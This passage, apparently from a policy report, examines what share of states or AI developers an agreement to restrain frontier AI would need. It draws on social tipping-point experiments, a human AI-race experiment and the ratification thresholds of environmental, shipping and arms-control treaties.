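The 40% figure depends on the 50% quorum that Karatayev and colleagues assumed, so it isn't an estimate of how many countries a real coalition needs. The order of events is more informative. Regional agreements protect early gains that a failed global negotiation would waste, which supports starting an AI coalition with middle powers. But when regions competed strongly with one another and had only local agreements, some never joined, and the United States and China fit that case better than any other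 countries do.

### A third of states, or a quarter of people

States sometimes adopt a rule because others have, even with no penalty for refusing or trade benefit for joining. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how this happens. At first, campaigners persuade a few governments that a new standard is right. If enough governments accept it, a "norm cascade" follows, in which others quickly adopt the standard to gain legitimacy or avoid looking bad, even without much pressure at home. Eventually people take it for granted.

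Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that this tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted the norm. A norm that reaches a third may still fail to spread further, although campaigners sometimes treat that share as a target.

A third of the UN's members is 65 states, and all of them could be states without a frontier developer.

Finnemore and Sikkink argued that it matters which states adopt a norm, and called a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. A state that neither makes nor uses landmines isn't critical to banning them. For a halt on frontier AI, the critical states are the United States, China and perhaps the few others that could supply or host a large project. If the norm spread only among other states, it would be mostly symbolic, although it might embarrass the critical states into negotiating.

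#### Where the 25% figure comes from

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues studied how conventions change among people by having ten online groups play a naming game. Pairs of players saw a picture of a face and earned money if they gave it the same name. After many rounds with different partners, each group settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to use another name every time. These people won over most of the others when they made up about a quarter of the group or more, but failed to change the convention when they made up less.

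*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) gathered results from many such studies. The average tipping point was 24% in computer models and 27% in studies of real people. Tipping was possible with as few as 10%, while some groups needed 43%.

Everall and colleagues counted cases in which a minority's norm became the majority's, so these averages measure how large the minority was when tipping happened, not how often a minority of 25% succeeds. Some populations may have no tipping point, and the review presents rapid change only as a possibility.

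Applying the figure to AI developers is harder still. In the naming game, nobody cared which name won as long as everyone used the same one, and the minority never wavered and had no reason to. An AI company that slows down loses revenue each month, as does any rival that copies it. There are also very few developers. If there are twelve, a quarter is three companies, which give a rival far fewer examples of the new behaviour than a person would see from a quarter of a population of thousands.

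#### A tipping point that depends on the stakes

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, show why no single percentage could be right. They put 1,020 people into 54 societies, usually of 20. In each round, people met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, their preferences switched to green. Anyone who chose a different colour from their partner paid a penalty, which was largest for those who left the norm first.

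The tipping threshold is the share of people who must already have switched before someone who doesn't expect to influence anyone else gains by switching too. It equals 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*, where *b* is the benefit of choosing the preferred colour and *p* is the largest penalty. The threshold is 25% if the benefit is half the penalty, and 45% if it is a tenth. If the remaining people still prefer the old norm, *b* is negative and the threshold rises above half.

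The experiments used thresholds of 23%, 30% and 43%. The model predicted that societies would switch in the first two cases and stay with blue in the third, even though everybody would eventually have preferred green. Across all versions of the experiment, its predictions were correct for 96% of societies. When people set the penalties for nonconformity themselves, they set them too high, so the bad norm persisted.

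Andreoni and colleagues treat the threshold as something policy can change. For AI, governments could lower it by making restraint more rewarding or by reducing what a developer loses when it slows down before its rivals. Protecting the companies that have already paused may help more than persuading one more company to pause.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Few experiments have tested these ideas on anything resembling AI development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports one in which 338 people played companies racing to develop a technology, two to a race. In each round a player chose safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The winner got a prize of 100,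 and players who tied split it.

Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability of this was the share of the player's own choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

People made unsafe choices 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't. People's general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

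Players' odds of making an unsafe choice roughly doubled when their rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker. Both findings came from looking through the data after the experiment, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

#### How many safe developers make safety pay

The payoffs also allow a calculation that Fernández Domingos and Han don't make themselves. Suppose a large population of developers, each of whom is either always safe or always unsafe, and each of whom races against one other chosen at random. With a maximum risk of *p*, the average payoffs over a race are:

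- 59 for a safe developer against a safe one
- 5.4 for a safe developer against an unsafe one
- 121.6(1 − *p*) for an unsafe developer against a safe one
- 68(1 − *p*) for an unsafe developer against another unsafe one

If a share *x* of the population is safe, a safe developer can expect 5.4 + 53.6*x*, and an unsafe one can expect (1 − *p*)(68 + 53.6*x*). The two are equal when

*x* = (68(1 − *p*) − 5.4) / (53.6*p*)

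Above that share, safety pays better and unsafe developers have a reason to switch. Below it, safe developers have a reason to give up.

| Maximum risk to an unsafe winner | Share of safe developers above which safety pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | no share is enough |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 90% | 3% |

The tipping threshold falls from about two thirds to a fifth as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 80%. At any risk below about 51%, an unsafe developer does better even when everybody else is safe. The share that must comply depends heavily on how much danger developers see in their own shortcuts, and those who see little may never switch to safe development. Regulators could use fines or liability to raise the private cost of unsafe development, and in this calculation that would have the same effect as raising the risk.

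People don't follow the calculation closely. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the experiment only at 10%, 60% and 90%. By the calculation, almost any number of safe rivals should be enough at 90%, but participants still made unsafe choices more than half the time. The game also leaves out harm to others, so an unsafe player can ruin only itself.

The calculation also leaves out developers who respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han considered two more strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with a safe round and the other with an unsafe round. Against a rival who is always safe, a developer using the second strategy takes one risk, gains half a step, and then stays safe and wins by that half step, with little chance of losing the prize. Always being safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90% risk, the only equilibrium is to start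 safely and then copy the rival. This suggests that a promise to slow down only as long as others do is harder to exploit than an unconditional one.

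## Environmental and shipping treaties with weighted thresholds

Several treaties have used weighted thresholds, usually alongside a minimum number of states. The table covers five of them, and its last column gives the state or group whose ratification, or formal consent, met the final condition.

| Treaty | Activation threshold | Adopted | In force | Years between | Who met the final condition |
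|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 11 states, two thirds of 1986 consumption | 1987 | 1989 | 1.3 | Probably the European Community |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 55 parties, 55% of developed countries' 1990 carbon dioxide | 1997 | 2005 | 7.2 | Russia |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 55 parties, 55% of world greenhouse gases | 2015 | 2016 | 0.9 | European Union |
| Ballast Water Convention | 30 states, 35% of merchant tonnage | 2004 | 2017 | 13.6 | Finland |
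| Hong Kong Convention (ship recycling) | 15 states, 40% of merchant tonnage, and a test of recycling volume | 2009 | 2025 | 16.1 | Bangladesh and Liberia |

All five seem to have had enough states before they had enough of the activity, so a few large participants controlled the timing.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The original treaty, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), limited five CFCs and three related chemicals called halons. It would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986 had ratified it by then.

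Ten states had ratified by the end of September 1988, including the United States and Japan, and Luxembourg and Portugal brought the number to twelve in October. The European Community and seven of its members ratified together on 16 December. They were large consumers, so their ratification probably took the treaty past the threshold of two thirds of consumption. The treaty entered into force on schedule with 29 states and the Community as parties.

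Members had to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998. If members had accounted for exactly two thirds of consumption and nobody else had changed, the full cut would have reduced the world total by only a third. The activation threshold was therefore well below the effectiveness threshold, and the treaty needed both more members and deeper cuts.

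#### Trade with non-members

Members agreed to restrict trade with states that stayed outside:

- Within a year, they would ban imports of the chemicals from non-members.
- From 1993, developing members could not export the chemicals to non-members. Other members could, but those exports would count against their own limits.
- They would draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those as well. Later they would consider products made with the chemicals but not containing them.
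- They would discourage exports of the technology and stop subsidising exports of equipment for making the chemicals.

A non-member could avoid the import bans if it supplied data showing that it was complying fully and the members agreed. An AI agreement could use a similar rule for Taiwan, which would have trouble signing.

Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* credits the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions with deterring states from staying out. The threat was credible because production would otherwise have moved to non-members, so members had their own reason to carry it out. Once enough states had joined, each of the rest did better by joining too. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members implied that they would restrict its trade, which was enough to deter it. By the time Barrett wrote, a decade after the treaty began,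 members had never needed to ban products that were made with ozone-depleting chemicals but did not contain them.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each limit by ten years if they stayed below that level. For a country of a billion people, that level was 300,000 tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of world CFC consumption in 1986. China and India joined only in 1991 and 1992, after richer members had agreed to a fund to cover developing countries' costs. Barrett argued that these payments created a second problem for the rich countries, because they now had to make sure they all paid.

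#### Tightening the limits

From 1990, members had to review the controls at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. They could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without negotiating a new treaty. If they couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those voting could decide, provided it represented at least half of the members' consumption of those chemicals. The decision would bind every member, including those that voted against it.

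The 50% cut was even harder to stop, because it would happen automatically unless two thirds of the voting members, together accounting for two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

In practice, members have made these decisions by consensus, but a state that expects to lose a vote has less reason to hold out. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 the developed countries moved their own deadline up to 1996. The voting rule's consumption test had given the most power to the countries that had caused most of the damage. Members also replaced that test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries.

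#### A few producers and a substitute

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. In March 1988, before the treaty took effect, DuPont announced that it would stop producing them. It and its competitors could sell replacements to the same customers, so under a worldwide limit they would lose one market but gain another. The treaty encouraged replacements by exempting technology for them from its restrictions on exports to non-members.

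Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced the ozone-depleting chemicals, don't destroy ozone, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. In 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase them down through the Kigali Amendment, which binds only those who ratify it. So far 164 have. The World Meteorological Organization expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

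#### What happened to the ozone layer

Every country has now ratified the Montreal Protocol. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, levels of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the hole appeared. WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to Wang's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*.

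New research summarised in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that space debris and feedstock emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Feedstocks are ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use to make other products, and the Montreal Protocol's limits largely exempt them.

### Kyoto and Paris

The two climate treaties used almost the same numbers, but Kyoto took eight times as long to begin.

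Kyoto set binding targets for developed countries that averaged 5.2% below their 1990 emissions, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Kyoto Enters Into Force* (2005). Only those countries' emissions counted towards the 55% threshold for entry into force. In 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew American support, which removed about 36% of the emissions that counted. Russia had another 17%, so the other developed countries could reach only about 47%. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* described Russia's ratification as vital. Russia ratified in November 2004 as the 128th party, which raised the share to 61.6%, according to the German environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt.

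Russia used its position well. Earlier in 2004, the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin responded by promising to speed up ratification. Russia also had little to lose by ratifying. Its industry had shrunk since 1990, so its emissions were far below its target and it could hope to sell the difference to other countries. Because the weights were based on 1990 emissions, Russia held a large share even though it no longer had to make cuts.

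On the day Kyoto took effect, a senior official quoted in UN News' *UN’s Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005) was already calling for cuts of up to 60%. A 5.2% cut by countries with 61.6% of the developed world's emissions amounts to only about 3% of the developed world's total. Canada withdrew, but the countries that stayed in met their targets, some by buying credits. By 2012, when the first target period ended, the world was emitting roughly 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990.

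Barrett warned in 1999 that the Kyoto Protocol might never take effect, or might not last if it did. He thought its negotiators had spent too much effort on targets and too little on how to enforce them or persuade states to take part. Copying the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would have been difficult, because making almost anything emits greenhouse gases and members would have had to estimate the emissions from producing every import.

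#### Why Paris was faster

The Paris Agreement's threshold was based on every country's emissions, and the two largest emitters joined early. The United States and China, with about 38% of the total, joined together in September 2016. Later that month, 31 countries joined at a single event in New York, bringing the total to 60 parties with 47.76% of emissions, according to IISD's *31 Countries Join Paris Agreement at UN High-Level Event* (2016). The European Union's ratification on 5 October took the agreement past its 55% threshold, as WRI's *Paris Agreement Crosses Threshold to Enter into Force* (2016) reported, and it entered into force thirty days later.

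The Paris Agreement was also easier to accept because each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Barrett had already described this kind of treaty in general terms, as one that every country joins because it requires too little of each. World emissions were still rising in 2024, eight years after the agreement took effect.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, but the agreement stayed in force throughout. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty doesn't end just because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, unless its text provides otherwise.

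This would matter more for a halt on AI. Suppose a treaty took effect when the United States and China joined, with 82% of the world's compute between them. If the United States then left, the treaty would still bind China. An AI agreement could avoid this with a clause that suspends its limits whenever the members' share of compute falls below a set level.

### Ballast water

Ships take on ballast water for stability and discharge it at their destination, along with whatever lives in it. A North American comb jelly spread this way contributed to the collapse of fisheries in the Black, Azov and Caspian seas, according to the UN's shipping agency (IMO, 2016). A single discharge can be enough to introduce a new species, and the damage is often irreversible. Harm from ballast water therefore resembles harm from one dangerous AI model more closely than the gradual loss of ozone does.

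The Ballast Water Convention had plenty of states but not enough ships:

| Date | States | Share of world tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 47 | 34.35% |
| Early 2016, after Belgium joined | 48 | 34.82% |
| 8 September 2016, after Finland joined | 52 | 35.14% |
| 19 October 2016, after Panama joined | 53 | 53.28% |
| July 2017 | 61 | 68.46% |

In November 2015, after Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana joined, the first figures suggested that the convention had passed 35%. The margin was 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points, according to Seatrade Maritime, and some of the data were unverified. IMO ordered a recount. In January it announced that the share was at most 34.56%, and ECO Magazine reported a final figure of 34.35%.

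Panama had 18.02% of world tonnage, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Accedes to Ballast Water Management Convention* (2016). If Panama had joined the Ballast Water Management Convention at the end of 2015, the treaty would have passed its threshold then. Panama instead joined six weeks after Finland's accession had already met the threshold.

The convention gave Panama a reason to join by then, though Panama may simply have been slow. Members must apply the rules to all foreign ships in their ports, including those from non-members. Once the convention was certain to take effect, Panamanian ships would have to comply in dozens of countries anyway, so Panama would gain little by staying out.

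The rules still took years to reach most ships because governments gave existing ships until as late as 2024 to meet the full standard, which usually meant installing treatment equipment. It is too early to know how much the convention has reduced invasions, partly because a new species can spread for years before anyone notices.

### Ship recycling

The Hong Kong Convention sets safety and environmental rules for breaking up old ships, most of which end up on beaches in South Asia. It could not take effect until its members had 40% of world tonnage, counted by where ships are registered. Members also needed yards that had recycled, in their best years, at least 3% as much tonnage as the members' combined fleets. This second requirement meant that countries with large ship registries could not bring the convention into force without countries that recycle ships, but it made the threshold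 harder to reach.

The Hong Kong Convention had only four members in early 2016, seven years after its adoption. Panama became the fifth later that year and accounted for 18 of the five members' combined 20 percentage points of tonnage, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Joins Hong Kong Convention*. Bangladesh, which has recycling yards, and Liberia, which has a huge ship registry, both joined on 26 June 2023. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023) reports that the 22 members then had 45.81% of world tonnage and reached 3.31% on the recycling test.

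A new member could have made the convention fail its recycling test. The members' recycling volume was 23.8 million gross tons, or 3.31% of their combined fleet, which implies a fleet of about 720 million. With that recycling volume, the convention would have failed the 3% test if the fleet had exceeded 795 million. This would have happened if a state with more than about 5% of world tonnage and no recycling yards had joined just before Bangladesh and Liberia, even though its fleet would have helped the convention meet the tonnage requirement.

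The rules took effect two years later, by which time the convention had 24 members with 57.15% of tonnage. Argus Media reported figures from the NGO Shipbreaking Platform, a campaign group, that at least 470 people had died in South Asian yards since 2009.

Early results are mixed. BIMCO (2026), an association of shipowners, called the convention's entry into force a turning point and described improvements across the region. Yards that don't comply can no longer import ships, and industry insiders in The Financial Express' *Bangladesh loses top spot in global shipbreaking* partly blamed this for a fall in Bangladesh's imports. But the convention doesn't ban breaking ships on beaches. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* (2026) found that 85% of the tonnage scrapped in 2025 went to beaches in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. Eleven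 workers died there, compared with nine in 2024, though the rules applied for only half of 2025. One fatal accident happened at a yard Bangladesh had approved under the convention.

### What a flag measures

Both shipping treaties count a ship towards the country whose flag it flies, which is often not the owner's country. Many countries run open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners for a fee. The table uses figures from UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), in millions of tons of carrying capacity. The world total is about 2,500 million tons.

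| Largest registries | Capacity | Largest owners | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | Greece | 397 |
| Panama | 350 | China | 377 |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | Japan | 243 |

No country is on both lists. The three registries have about 45% of world capacity, so by this measure they could meet either treaty's tonnage test on their own. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Greece could therefore join without adding much to the tonnage count, even though its shipowners decide where many ships are scrapped.

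Registration is also easy to change. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform describes a gas carrier that switched from the Spanish flag to the Bahamas in September 2025 and to St Kitts and Nevis in December, before it reached a beach in Bangladesh. The group thinks the aim was to avoid EU recycling rules. A tonnage count can therefore include a ship for most of its life but no longer include it when it is scrapped, which is when recycling rules matter.

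Compute, like shipping tonnage, can be credited to different countries depending on how it is counted. If an American cloud company built a large data centre in a Gulf state and rented it to a French developer, counting chips by owner, location or user would each credit a different country. A developer could also move a training run to rented chips in a non-member country much faster than an owner can reflag a ship. A count by location would be the easiest to check by inspection, but the agreement would also need to bind the companies that own and use the chips, wherever they are based.

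Measurement would also be harder for AI. The IMO needed about two months to settle a difference of less than one percentage point, even though ships are listed in public registers. Estimates of AI compute are far less certain, and the uncertainty about Google DeepMind alone amounts to nearly 9% of the world total.

### What crossing the threshold predicted

Passing the threshold was a fairly good sign that more states would join. The Ballast Water Convention nearly doubled its share of tonnage in the ten months after Finland joined, and every state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. States that had been waiting could now be sure the rules would apply, and in these two treaties they had something to lose by staying out. But all the treaties here crossed their thresholds, so we can't tell from them how often a treaty with a weighted threshold never takes effect.

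Meeting a treaty's threshold for entry into force was a poor predictor of whether the harm would fall. Paris and Montreal both took effect quickly, but only Montreal solved most of its problem. Kyoto started with a larger share of the emissions its threshold counted than Paris did, but Kyoto's count excluded the developing countries, where emissions were growing fastest. The Hong Kong Convention now includes four of the main ship-recycling countries, yet most ships are still broken up on beaches because its rules allow it. Montreal had an advantage because its members could keep tightening its requirements while countries outside it lost access to trade.

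### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like CFCs, AI chips are made by a few companies that governments can regulate. A threat to cut off outsiders' chips would also be credible, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were, because frontier development might otherwise move abroad.

The main difficulty with copying Montreal's threshold is that compute is much more concentrated than CFC consumption was. A treaty that required eleven states with two thirds of compute could take effect with only the United States, which has 72%, and ten countries that have none, leaving China free to continue. Because China has only about 10%, the threshold would have to exceed 90% to require China's participation. At that level, other countries with a combined share of just over 10% could also block the treaty.

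Setting separate thresholds for separate activities, as the Hong Kong Convention does, could avoid part of this problem. An AI treaty could require members to account for, say, 80% of compute and 80% of advanced chip production. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, so its participation or formal compliance would be essential however few chips it owned. Both thresholds could still be met without China, so negotiators who considered it indispensable would do better to name it in the treaty.

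Setting an AI treaty's weights from a base year would also be a problem. Montreal and Kyoto fixed their weights in advance, so the threshold stayed the same while governments were ratifying. But the stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If ratification took as long as Montreal's did, chips from the base year would make up only about a fifth of the stock when the treaty took effect. Using current figures would avoid this, but a country could then gain blocking power by buying chips during the negotiations.

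If an AI treaty adapted Montreal's voting rule to require approval from members with half of the coalition's compute, nothing could pass without the United States, while China could be outvoted. China would probably refuse to join on those terms. Montreal's automatic 50% cut is a more useful model. An AI treaty could lower its cap on training runs each year as algorithms improve, unless a large majority voted against the reduction.

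#### Substitutes and doubts about the harm

The lack of a substitute is a bigger obstacle. A customer who wants a refrigerator doesn't much care which gas is inside it, so DuPont could stop selling CFCs and still keep the customer. Someone who wants the most capable AI would notice if developers stopped improving it. Companies could go on selling their existing models or build specialised systems for medicine and engineering, but they can do that already, so a halt would open no new market to replace the one they lost.

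People also disagree much more about the danger from AI than they did about ozone depletion. Scientists could measure the hole over Antarctica and show which chemicals were causing it, although governments acted before the science was complete and Montreal's preamble describes its limits as precautionary. The worst AI harms have not happened, and a government that waited for similar evidence might wait too long. Agreement about the danger is also not enough, since most governments accepted that climate change was harmful and still did little under Kyoto.

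Ozone loss was additive and slow, so the Montreal Protocol could let developing countries delay compliance for ten years. An AI treaty meant to prevent a single dangerous model could not give such a delay to any country capable of building one. The Ballast Water Convention addressed a harm closer to the kind a single violator can cause, so its members applied the rules to every ship that entered their ports. Governments could similarly refuse to admit AI services from developers that don't comply. This would pressure companies that need foreign customers, but not a developer that builds a dangerous model and uses it only internally.

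## Weapons treaties with named holdouts or absent great powers

Negotiators who think an AI treaty is worthless without China could name China in its entry-into-force clause. Two nuclear treaties named required states this way, with very different results. Other weapons treaties require only a set number of ratifications, so they can take effect without any great power.

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Opened for signature | In force | Ratified by permanent members of the UN Security Council |
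|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | US, UK, Soviet Union and 40 others | 1968 | 1970 | All five, but France and China only in 1992 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 listed states | 1996 | Not yet | UK and France |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | 1993 | 1997 | All five |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Any 40 | 1997 | 1999 | UK and France |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 | 2017 | 2021 | None |

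### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the UK, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. Other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament.

The three states named in the entry-into-force clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were its sponsors, and they gave up little by joining. The treaty's success depended more on industrial countries that the clause did not name, which could have built a bomb and agreed not to. Two of them, West Germany and Japan, ratified in 1975 and 1976, years after the treaty took effect.

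In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because American security guarantees gave allies less reason to want a bomb, and American pressure ended secret weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan. The compliance that mattered was clearly that of the states capable of building a bomb, most of which held back.

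Inspections have been weaker than the membership figures suggest. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The agency can't punish anyone itself. Sanctions led to a deal in 2015 that limited the programme, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran kept complying at first, then complied less and less as American sanctions tightened.

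Six months after their 2026 review conference, the treaty's members still disagreed over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026).

### The test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It can't enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it. These states all had nuclear power or research reactors when they negotiated the treaty. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

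India objected to being on the list. It blocked consensus at the negotiating conference in 1996, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote.

Requiring all 44 listed states to ratify gives each of them a veto. If each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, all 44 would ratify with a probability of about 10%. At 99% each, the probability would be about 64%.

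#### Why testing almost stopped anyway

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, about 40 a year, before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. There have been about ten in the thirty years since, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea. No state that signed the treaty has openly tested a nuclear weapon in that time.

The halt in nuclear testing began before the treaty. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, dates the moratorium by the United States, Russia, the UK and France to 1992, although France broke it with a last series of tests in 1995 and 1996. China stopped testing in 1996, India and Pakistan stopped after a short series in 1998, and North Korea has not tested since 2017.

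The five main nuclear powers also had less to gain from further tests. They could maintain their existing designs with computer simulations and experiments that don't cause a chain reaction. The United States had the most data from past tests, so if everyone resumed testing, its rivals would probably learn more than it would.

Cheating on any useful scale would also be hard to hide. The treaty's global sensor network has been running provisionally for years and detected all six North Korean tests. In a speech published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball said the network works better than the negotiators expected.

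But without the missing ratifications, the test ban treaty is not in force, so its members cannot demand on-site inspections at short notice. The United States alleges that China carried out a very low-yield test in June 2020. China denies it, the seismic data are inconclusive, and nobody can settle the question without an inspection. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis." The UN's disarmament chief warned that this could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Funding problems also threaten the monitoring (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*).

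As of October 2026, though, the moratorium was holding. It depended on compliance by the five states that had carried out nearly all the tests. Apart from India, Pakistan and North Korea, whether the other 39 states on the list ratified made little difference to the number of explosions.

The most useful lesson for AI is that the test ban's monitoring began before the treaty took effect. An agreement that named the United States, China and the main chipmaking states could set up its inspectorate as soon as a few of them had signed. It should also allow on-site inspections from the start, which the test ban does not.

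The moratorium itself would be harder to copy. The nuclear powers stopped testing when they had little left to learn from it, whereas the leading AI developers expect each new training run to be worth billions of dollars. Training runs also produce no seismic waves for monitors to detect, unlike underground nuclear tests.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention would enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996. The United States and Russia had not yet ratified, though together they held more than 90% of the stocks that states later declared.

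Hungary's ratification set a date. The convention would now begin on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States, and a latecomer would have no part in setting up the inspectorate. Members would also restrict trade with states outside:

- They could not supply non-members with the most dangerous chemicals, which have almost no peaceful uses.
- From 2000, they could not trade with non-members in a second group, which industry uses in modest amounts.
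- They could export a third group, which industry uses in bulk, only if the buyer's government certified that the use was peaceful.

The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports, and lobbied for the treaty. The United States and China ratified four days before the deadline, and Russia followed in November.

The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. Members declared roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023.

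Members have committed the best-known violations since then. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and Wasil and colleagues report that it lost some of its rights under the convention as a result. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile. Western governments have blamed it for nerve agent poisonings in 2018 and 2020, which it denies.

The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the treaty that banned them. Wasil and colleagues note that the programme came to light only through defectors. The treaty had no inspections, although it couldn't have taken effect without the Soviet Union, one of three states its text required. Making a treaty depend on a particular state's membership can bring that state in without ensuring that it complies.

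Controlling chemical weapons depended on covering most of the world's stocks, and two states held nearly all of them. The 65 ratifications helped mainly by giving those two states a deadline. A coalition of middle powers might hope to impose a similar deadline on the United States with an AI treaty that threatened its exports.

The comparison makes that plan look more promising than it is, because chemical weapons were no longer worth much to the American military. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, so by 1997 the United States was protecting its exports by giving up weapons it was already destroying. The choice would be much harder for an American government that valued frontier AI as highly as its companies do.

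### The Mine Ban Treaty

By the mid-1990s, UN talks on landmines had stalled because they needed every state's agreement, including those that used mines most. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the talks in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a complete ban, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The treaty covers antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. It took effect in March 1999 without the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined.

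The Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual report by the campaign against landmines, tracks what treaty members and non-members do. The table gives its findings for mid-2024 to October 2025, except for the size of non-members' stockpiles, which comes from earlier estimates.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Growing signs of use by Ukraine. Thailand accuses Cambodia, which denies it | Extensive use by Russia and Myanmar. Reported use by Iran and North Korea along their borders |
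| Production | 36 former producers have stopped officially. Companies and individuals in Ukraine appear to make mines | India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing or developing mines. Eight others have not ruled it out |
| Stockpiles | 94 states have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine have missed their deadlines | Tens of millions, more than half of them Russian |

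Armed groups also used mines in ten member states, and a government can't stop that just by signing.

The gap between the two columns overstates what the treaty achieved, because states that had little use for mines were the most willing to join. The destruction of 55 million stockpiled mines is better evidence, since many of the states that owned them, such as Italy and France, had once manufactured mines.

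Global Rift also credits the treaty with making mines shameful, and says that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using them. Some evidence supports this, since Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States have stopped making antipersonnel mines without joining the treaty. But the American ban on exporting them began in 1992, five years before the treaty, and the United States seemingly reversed it in 2024 by sending mines to Ukraine. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the Monitor began in 1999.

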